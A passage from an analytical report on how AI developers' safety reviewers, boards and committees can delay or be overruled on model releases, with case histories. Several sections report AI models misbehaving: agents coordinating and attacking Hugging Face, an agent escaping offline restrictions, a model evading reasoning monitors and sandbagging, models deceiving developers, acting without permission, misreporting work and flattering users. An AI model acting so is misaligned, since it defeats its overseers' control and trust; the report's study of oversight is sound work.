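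OpenAI has some indirect checks. Its employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits on sensitive material, and might notice if the company did something else. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision", though it may summarise or redact it. The board's safety committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But Leadership does not have to tell either of them that it has rejected the group's advice, and directors are unlikely to ask about a disagreement they don't know about.

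Accepting the remaining risk is subtler, because the executive doesn't have to dispute any of the group's facts. OpenAI gives Leadership the job of "accepting any residual risks". Suppose the group reports that a model's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and that it is worried about the other 5%. The executive can agree with both figures and launch anyway. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no number for "sufficiently", so the executive can present almost any launch as consistent with the rule.

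Canada's OSFI also lets a bank's approver accept a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating measures or a justification. No organisation could operate if it had to eliminate every risk. But OSFI also expects a record of who reviewed the model and who approved it, so that an investigator can later identify both, whereas OpenAI's 2026 framework asks only for a written justification.

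### When a competitor has already released

OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. It also promises to share information supporting its claim to be more protective. These conditions are stricter than those for any other way OpenAI can bypass its own safeguards, but they do not require it to notify the board.

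Such a clause can be reasonable. In the earlier worked example, models flagged by the accurate reviewer had a 47% chance of being unsafe, far above the 9% limit for someone who counted the whole harm of 100. If a rival has already released something similar, and 90 of the 100 would happen anyway, an unsafe second release adds only 10 in harm, the same as the gain from a safe one. The reviewer's limit then rises to 50%, so the reviewer should agree to the launch.

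But if 80 of the 100 would happen anyway, the extra harm is 20, the limit is 33%, and the reviewer should still refuse. The decision depends on whether the rival has already caused 80% or 90% of the harm, and nobody can estimate that to within ten percentage points. OpenAI has chosen the right test, but the estimate is made by its own employees, and the company wants to launch.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival would still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. If the rival's safeguards stopped half of all attacks and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could cut its own to 51% and keep the promise. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large cut if someone applies it honestly. If no one does, the least careful company to reach a capability level sets the standard for the rest.

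A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's ordinary reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A dangerous release elsewhere may therefore make the group more lenient. Leadership would then have nothing to overrule, and OpenAI might have no relaxation to announce.

Other developers have similar clauses. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted them too. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a danger that already exists elsewhere may not count. Until this year, Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability without them, but the company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk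 and press the American government to regulate. The February 2026 change went further by allowing a close competitor to be a reason not to pause, even if that competitor has done nothing reckless. Anthropic keeps its commitments about competitors in an appendix to the policy.

### Rewriting the framework

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard decision-making process. Leadership therefore decides whether to change the rules that limit it. This arrangement comes close to the revocable authority that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy described. The board could presumably reverse a change, but OpenAI does not promise to tell the board before making one.

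The newer framework has more safeguards against quiet changes. OpenAI lets the Safety Advisory Group, several named officers and executive leadership propose updates, and its legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI must publish them with its justifications within 30 days of the update. That wording seems to allow a change to take effect, and a model to launch under it, up to 30 days before the public hears of the change.

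Anthropic's 2025 procedure was stricter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, the board approved them after consulting the trust, and the company published the new text before it took effect. These steps still did not prevent large changes. The policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, and Anthropic's August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company that moves a threshold changes what its reviewers will conclude about the next model without having to overrule them.

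OpenAI, by contrast, promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year but has published no new version since April 2025. As Not For Private Gain points out, the text still describes a corporate structure that OpenAI abandoned in October 2025. Outsiders can at least compare frequent amendments line by line. When a company changes without updating its framework, its executives have to make up the missing rules, and reviewers have less to hold them to.

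| Route | Operative words | Written reasons | Notice to the board | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reject a recommendation | "approve or reject" | For the group's advice, not for its rejection | Not automatic | Reasoning for major releases, possibly redacted |
| OpenAI: accept the remaining risk | "accepting any residual risks" | Yes, under the 2026 framework | Not automatic | Reasoning for major releases, possibly redacted |
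| OpenAI: relax safeguards after a rival's release | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Information to show that it is still more protective than the rival | Not mentioned | Yes |
| OpenAI: rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* | "standard decision-making process" | The group makes a recommendation | Not mentioned | No deadline |
| OpenAI: rewrite the *Frontier Governance Framework* | "for oversight" | Yes, for material changes | Yes, for material changes | Within 30 days of the update |
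| Anthropic: rewrite its policy (2025 procedure) | Board approval, after consulting the trust | Change log | Board must approve | Before the change takes effect |

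## Board committees that can delay a release

OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice and prepare to launch a model anyway, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can then delay the launch. It appears to be the only board committee at a large AI developer with publicly documented power over releases. Its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays. OpenAI has not said which models the requests concerned or why the committee made them.

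### From recommendations to delays

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five members were senior staff who worked under him, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose decisions they were reviewing.

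OpenAI's safety committee spent 90 days examining the company's safety procedures, and its recommendations included more independent oversight. The company agreed, and in September *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) named four outside directors as members of the committee. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined OpenAI's board that summer. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted Altman's removal from the committee as an attempt to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

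The new committee could do more than recommend. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The wording left unclear whether a delay needed the full board's agreement. If it did, Altman, who was still a director, would have a vote on delaying his own company's model. OpenAI also did not say who would judge whether the concerns had been addressed.

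The first committee included the people who knew most about OpenAI's models, and they answered to Altman. The second committee was independent of him, but it had to learn about the models from "company leadership", which would brief it on the safety evaluations for each major release.

OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new framework with clearly defined criteria for launches. This could have given the committee more power than delaying any one model, because every later launch would have to meet the criteria. But when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework seven months later, it left management to decide on future changes to it.

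### The committee under the nonprofit

OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 under which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which means its charter gives it a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated the plan and allowed it on conditions. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), said the concessions it had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

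The conditions placed the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain's summary, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can observe its board meetings. A later section discusses how far these conditions could be enforced.

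The committee's formal power changed from delaying releases to approving them. But Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The word "request" suggests that the company could refuse, as it could not with a requirement, though Kolter may have been speaking loosely. Jordan News, in *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, instead credits the committee with final authority over releases.

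The contract would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI has published neither it nor the nonprofit board's resolution on the scope of the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders do not know what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Kolter seems to interpret the phrase broadly, since he told O'Brien that the committee's concerns run from biological weapons to the effect of chatbots on mental health. A product manager trying to meet a launch date might interpret it more narrowly.

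### Two formal delays

In the same interview, Kolter would not say whether the committee, whose proceedings were confidential, had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He answered six months later as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk over the company's move away from nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of 12 May 2026, in which Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

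This is the best public evidence that reviewers above the chief executive can slow down a launch at an AI developer. It also suggests that the committee uses its informal power more than its formal one. Like a bank validator with an unfinished review, Kolter's committee can delay a model without accusing the product team of anything, just by asking a question that takes the team a week to answer. Some of these delays may have happened because busy directors took a while to read the file, rather than out of caution.

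The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or it may have censored itself, as Aghion and Tirole would warn, and asked only for delays that executives would accept. The number of delays is also hard to judge without knowing how many models the committee has reviewed. Two formal delays would be 10% of 20 models, but only 5% of 40. Berg's risk managers refused 20% of mortgages, though a refusal is a stronger step than a delay.

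It matters more whether the developers used the delays to test or repair the models. OpenAI has not disclosed how long the two delays lasted, what worried the committee or what the developers did in response.

We know about the delays only because Musk sued. The restructuring conditions require the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when and how the committee has used its powers. OpenAI had not published one when the campaign wrote in September 2026, and it appears not to have done so by late November, a year after the restructuring.

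### The missing committee in the Astra announcements

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, was probably the most difficult release the committee has faced. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release during the summer. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed the safeguards were now good enough for release. The announcement uses "we" throughout and does not mention the committee. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day of the release, does not mention the committee either.

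OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the committee on major releases, so the committee probably reviewed Astra. But neither document confirms that it reviewed or approved the release, or that it asked for any of the summer's delays. Kolter testified in May, so the two formal delays he described must have happened earlier.

The evidence on Astra was mixed, and a good reviewer would have had many questions. OpenAI gave models very hard cyber tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

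However, Astra was harder to supervise than Sol. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, and Astra was better at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so undetected. A director might reasonably ask how far to trust the tests in which Astra behaved well. OpenAI said that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

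### What reaches the directors

Management can brief the committee only on what management knows. In May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand why it mattered. The same agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so its executives could not have warned the directors any sooner.

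But they could have heard about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain says outsiders do not know whether anyone told them. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident. This is a sensible job for a board committee, but it comes after the company decided in June and July to continue its evaluations. Both of the committee's known formal interventions concerned delays to models.

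Better access to the raw evidence would help directors only a little. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the attack. A director who spent ten seconds on each would need about 24 working days to skim them all. Directors need summaries, and at present the people who write them work for the company under review.

OpenAI added a second channel in 2024 when it promised the committee regular contact with people from its safety and security teams. This should make it harder for executives to leave out bad news, if staff feel free to speak. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired wrote an open letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the dismissals, and how OpenAI communicated about them, have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns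 and to work with outside experts as they used to.

They are not neutral about their own dismissal, and they acknowledge that other accounts of it are circulating. But Tomek Korbak had worked on why models like Astra had become harder to monitor, and the committee needs to hear about that kind of problem from a specialist. If people in that position keep quiet, the directors have only the executives' account.

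California sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these claims. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the break-in. If the figure of 80 is right, it would be useful to know how many of those incidents management reported to the committee.

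### Part-time members and borrowed staff

All the committee's members are part-time directors, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they have staff. Nathan Calvin told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire people. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin co-wrote, found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired several people for its philanthropy.

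In *Musk v. Altman*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, added to critics' concerns by calling the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His remarks were less damning than they sound, because the question was whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the Foundation was not designed to do such research. But checking someone else's safety work also takes time and expertise, which are limited on a board of four or five directors with other jobs.

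The restructuring conditions require the company to provide staff and resources to the Foundation free of charge. This should solve the funding problem, but an engineer on loan to the committee may have to criticise a model and then ask its developers for a job a few months later. Banks try to shield validators from that sort of pressure, and the committee would be better off with a few analysts whom only it could dismiss.

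The committee became more expert on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded an alignment research organisation and worked on testing frontier models for the American government. He joined six days after Astra's release, so he had no part in any decision the committee made about it.

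Christiano is unlikely to be a timid reviewer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also writes that his fellow committee members and OpenAI's leadership take the problem seriously, which partly answers the critics, although he had only just joined the board.

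In the same statement, Christiano says that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Outsiders can say very little about his own committee by that standard, because it works in confidence. Directors may also become more guarded in public, because California's complaint against the Foundation, on whose board Christiano sits, uses a sentence that appears in his statement. The complaint attributes the sentence to "current and former employees".

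### Directors on both boards

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to control. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counts 11 Foundation directors, of whom only Kolter and Christiano are not on the company's board. The restructuring conditions required a second such director within a year, and Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the deadline.

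Because of the overlap, it matters whether the committee can act alone. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still members, the committee has five members, and the two who are independent of the company's board need one more vote for a majority. On the Foundation's full board, they would need four more votes from a group that includes Altman.

If the company ignored the committee and released a model anyway, the Foundation could remove the company's directors. But nine of the 11 people who would make that decision are company directors themselves.

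Having the same people on both boards is defensible. They see the company's information as it arrives and can raise concerns when the company makes decisions. The restructuring conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. On those questions, a person who sits on both boards should have the same duty in each role.

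That argument depends on directors recognising a question as one of safety and then ignoring financial considerations. Critics doubt that directors can do this. *OpenAI Report Card* says that D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras, a company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. A bank would not normally choose a validator with a stake in the result, though a business tie does not show that anyone voted badly, and a large customer may want a safer product more than an early one.

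The Foundation itself has a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost it about $2 billion. In March, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its directors owe their duty to the mission, not to the size of the endowment, but they could honestly believe that a richer Foundation would do more good. So even a director with no personal interest in the company has a reason to hesitate before delaying a lucrative model.

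Outside shareholders may soon have more influence too. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no equivalent committee with a published power to delay a release. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it gave the trust the right to elect and remove a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less to gain from its profits than the OpenAI Foundation has from OpenAI's.

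If OpenAI's committee learned on a Friday that the company would release a dangerous model on Monday, it could ask for a delay. Anthropic's trustees, in the same situation, could only contact the directors they had elected, who would then have to persuade the board to order the chief executive to wait. If the board refused, the trustees could replace their directors, but probably not before the release.

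Over a longer period, the trust may have more power. A trust that elects most of the board can choose directors willing to dismiss a chief executive who keeps taking unacceptable risks. A chief executive who knows this may be more careful without anyone having to intervene. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar power over the company's board, but would have to use it largely against its own members.

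The trustees also need to know what the company is doing. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to notify the board and the trust before certain deployments, but not to get their consent. The directors could still have stopped a release, because a board can give orders to its chief executive. But a committee with a written power to delay releases has an advantage, because executives expect its review and have to leave time for it, whereas directors who call an emergency vote are publicly opposing their own management.

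A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's 2023 announcement. Trustees who became too unpopular with investors could therefore lose the power to elect directors, although getting a large majority of shareholders to agree is harder than getting a chief executive's approval.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

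None of the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 explicitly gives a committee of directors the power to delay or refuse a release. Google DeepMind's comes closest, since a "corporate governance body" approves some of the company's releases, but that body could be a committee of managers.

Directors at these companies could still tell the chief executive to hold a model back. At Meta this would take unusual courage, because Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman and controls enough votes to replace directors who oppose him. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for a board committee, but each company decides what its committee can refuse.

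## Releases that safety reviewers questioned

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. The two companies had set up the board to check powerful models for major risks before either company released them. The board had something close to approval authority, so Microsoft should have waited for its review before starting the tests.

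Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). He said he had heard that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some had used an early version without the board's prior review, and said the board had approved them afterwards. Because Microsoft largely confirmed Kokotajlo's account after first disputing it, the account is better evidence than most in this field.

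The Deployment Safety Board did not object before the tests in India because nobody had asked it to review them. The JPMorgan office with the faulty spreadsheets, by contrast, had submitted its model for review. By the time the safety board learned of the tests, it could only endorse them or tell a very large partner to withdraw something that was already running. OpenAI's directors were no better informed. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, reports that one director heard about the tests from an employee just after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned them.

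### A recommendation removed from a report

In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch of the company's chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation against release from their report and played down the risks, according to Nico Grant and Karen Weise's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (New York Times, 2023). Google released Bard to a limited number of users that month.

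Gennai told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added risks to it. A manager is entitled to correct a subordinate's mistakes, and the two sides seem to agree that she changed the text. They disagree about whether she weakened it, and people outside Google would need both versions to check.

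The reviewers could only advise, and their advice reached the executives in someone else's words. An executive who reads a list of risks with no recommendation may reasonably assume the reviewers were content. Britain's PRA expects bank validators to have direct access to the board, which they would need in a case like this.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 on a date its leaders had chosen before the safety tests were finished. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) that the company squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. One employee complained that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

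The Wall Street Journal later reported, in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), that the testers had nine days and worked twenty hours a day. It also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In August 2024, OpenAI published a rating of "medium" for persuasion, which its rules permitted for a released model. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed employees, but they agree that the testers were short of time, and OpenAI's reply does not really contradict that.

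The testers complained about the process, but they finished the tests and the model passed. OpenAI's leaders had the final decision under the safety framework of the time, but there is no public sign that the testers formally recommended against release. A reviewer who gets the work late usually has to accept it, as Aghion and Tirole illustrate with the example of a thesis jury.

### Testers who thought a model was "slightly off"

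The clearest case of a developer giving other evidence more weight than reviewers' advice is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had told the company before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

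However, the new version had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported later that year, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that people in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, and that the doubts had come from the team responsible for the chatbot's tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the testers' impressions, and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision.

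The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. The testers had not specifically identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. The user trial also measured the wrong thing, since people often enjoy flattery and more frequent use could result from the fault. The Preparedness Framework was no help to the testers because it covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

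OpenAI then said that it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trials looked good. It also said that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. This partly solves the problem that executives cannot check a specialist's hunch. But OpenAI did not give the testers the power to block a launch, so somebody else still has to decide whether their concerns are serious enough.

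This account deserves more weight than most company statements because OpenAI was admitting a mistake. But it is still OpenAI's explanation of its own decision, written a week after millions of people had seen the result.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests, relayed in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between those two kinds of behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety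 concerns* quotes her statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

It is much less clear who made the decision. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, comes closest to identifying an objector, attributing the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers voiced. Other press reports attribute the decision to "OpenAI". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that the company acted without a government telling it to.

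Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designated would have decided. The board's safety committee could also have asked for a delay, as it had at least twice before. The most likely explanation is that the safety staff reported poor results and the executives agreed with them. Jain's prominence suggests that the safety staff's findings strongly influenced the decision, but Jain may have been explaining a decision that someone else made.

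If so, advice worked in this case, though the problem was fairly easy. A business will complain or cancel if it pays for an agent that ignores its instructions and then misdescribes its work, so OpenAI would have borne a good part of the cost of releasing a faulty model. In the earlier worked example, an executive heeds an accurate reviewer once the company bears a little over 11% of the harm. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious at the time, because it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before and its president was due at the White House the next day.

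OpenAI also faced pressure not to abandon the model. Jackson points out that the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it intends to build later versions on the same base model as 6.1, so it lost some months of sales rather than the whole investment.

OpenAI's "bar" is also unclear. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, although it often seemed to know that it was in a simulation. GPT-6.1 may have been worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter since releasing GPT-6, but outsiders cannot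 tell without comparable scores for both models.

By then, OpenAI had also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. A failed test could presumably hold a model back without anyone having to object. OpenAI does not say whether the same test governs public release or who may waive it.

### Stopping and resuming work

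Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders let the suspicious activity continue, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations soon after the agents crashed a server. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. It is also not known whether anyone told the board's safety committee about the earlier incidents, although Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said related incidents had "been happening for a while".

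The main problem here was a lack of objections. The responders had a reason to stop the work but did not think it was strong enough. Many of their colleagues could not have objected, because they did not know what was happening. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said after the incident that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Not For Private Gain adds that the monitors which read a model's written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

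Reviewers could not have used a veto over releases either, because OpenAI was only testing these models. OpenAI later said that retrospective tests indicated the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company had adequate safeguards but did not apply them to its own experiments.

OpenAI responded better to the next serious alarm. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round the restrictions meant to keep it offline and used a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

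Two and a half hours is still a long time under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August, by which the pause should have come about 45 minutes after the breach began. OpenAI may have given the alert a lower priority, or restrained the agent before stopping the whole run. If it did neither, the staff on duty took far longer than the rule allows, even though the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to continue.

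### Delays that chief executives announced

In the most recent case, Dario Amodei disclosed on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

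Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the figure to the model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is pausing releases until the classifiers improve, and has separately postponed early training on the next model by six weeks, from November to January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that Amodei called the training postponement proactive and not a response to an incident, so it offers little evidence of how Anthropic treats a reviewer's objection.

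The paused releases are more informative, because somebody evidently tested the classifiers and found them inadequate. Amodei wrote that "we found they were not yet at the standard" required. He didn't say there whether a safety team had to argue for the pause or whether the sales staff argued against it. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before the essay appeared, so some people probably didn't want a delay. The company had still kept updating its existing Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months.

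OpenAI has described its own delays in much the same way. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model a week before its planned launch to allow more tests of "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research: "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI released the model in August. It said it had deliberately trained a version to be dangerous, and that the Safety Advisory Group found that even this version fell short of High capability. The delay may have been for that work, which would make it a good example of a company using extra time to learn about a model's risks.

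When OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, Altman again gave the explanation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded from internal evaluations that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. The same article says Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. By November, Anthropic was holding models back. If one of its reviewers had argued for holding them back in August and been overruled, the public would probably not know.

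### What the public record leaves out

A reviewer's objection can stay hidden whether or not the company accepts it. Nobody outside notices if a product team fixes the fault and launches a week late, or if an executive overrules the reviewer and nothing bad happens. OpenAI's April 2025 update became a scandal because millions of people could see the flattery for themselves. Had the flattery been half as strong, OpenAI might have kept the update, and the public would never have heard about the testers.

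Public estimates of how often AI companies accept safety reviewers' objections can be badly distorted by which cases become known. Suppose reviewers across the industry raise 100 objections, of which their companies accept 60 and overrule 40. Outsiders who hear mainly from unhappy employees might learn of 10 overrides and 3 accepted objections, and conclude that companies accept 23% of objections. Those who hear mainly from company announcements might learn of 2 overrides and 30 accepted objections, and conclude that the rate is 94%.

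The real record seems to have moved from the first situation towards the second. Current or former employees revealed the cases from 2022 to 2024, which make the companies look reckless, but the companies themselves confirmed or announced most of the 2026 delays, which make them look careful. Companies may well have become more cautious after the summer's break-ins, but part of the change could be in who discloses the cases. Executives who are publicly calling for slower development have a reason to mention their own delays.

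Jackson expects cynics to say that OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to make the model sound powerful, and replies that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. That is a fair defense of OpenAI's sincerity, but a sincere company can still keep quiet about the reviewers it overruled.

Reviewers' mistakes are also missing from the record. If a company overrules an unnecessary objection, the model works and no reporter writes about it, and if the company accepts the objection, nobody finds out that the model was safe. Yet the case for a veto depends heavily on how often reviewers flag safe models, as the two worked examples showed. An annual count of objections, delays and overrides at each developer would help, even without the models' names. Companies would have to include informal objections, or the figures would miss cases like the flattering update.

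### Which outcomes a veto would have changed

| Case | Who raised a concern, and their power | Who decided | Outcome | Evidence | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India (2022) | Nobody beforehand; a joint board was meant to review first | Microsoft | Tests ran; board approved later | Former employee; Microsoft partly confirmed | Same |
| Google's Bard (March 2023) | Two reviewers; advice only | Google executives | Limited release | Press report; director disputes its meaning | Probably delayed |
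| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Testers short of time; advice only | OpenAI's leaders | Released on schedule | Mostly unnamed employees | Probably the same |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Expert testers; advice only | OpenAI | Released, then withdrawn | OpenAI's own account | Possibly stopped |
| Open-weight model (July 2025) | Not named | Altman announced it | Delayed, then released | Company statements | Same |
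| Work before the Hugging Face break-in (June–July 2026) | Responders advised that stopping was not required | Not public | Work continued, then resumed after a crash | OpenAI's disclosures, collected by a critic | Same |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's researchers; probably advice only | Not public | Shelved | Company statement and press reports | Same |
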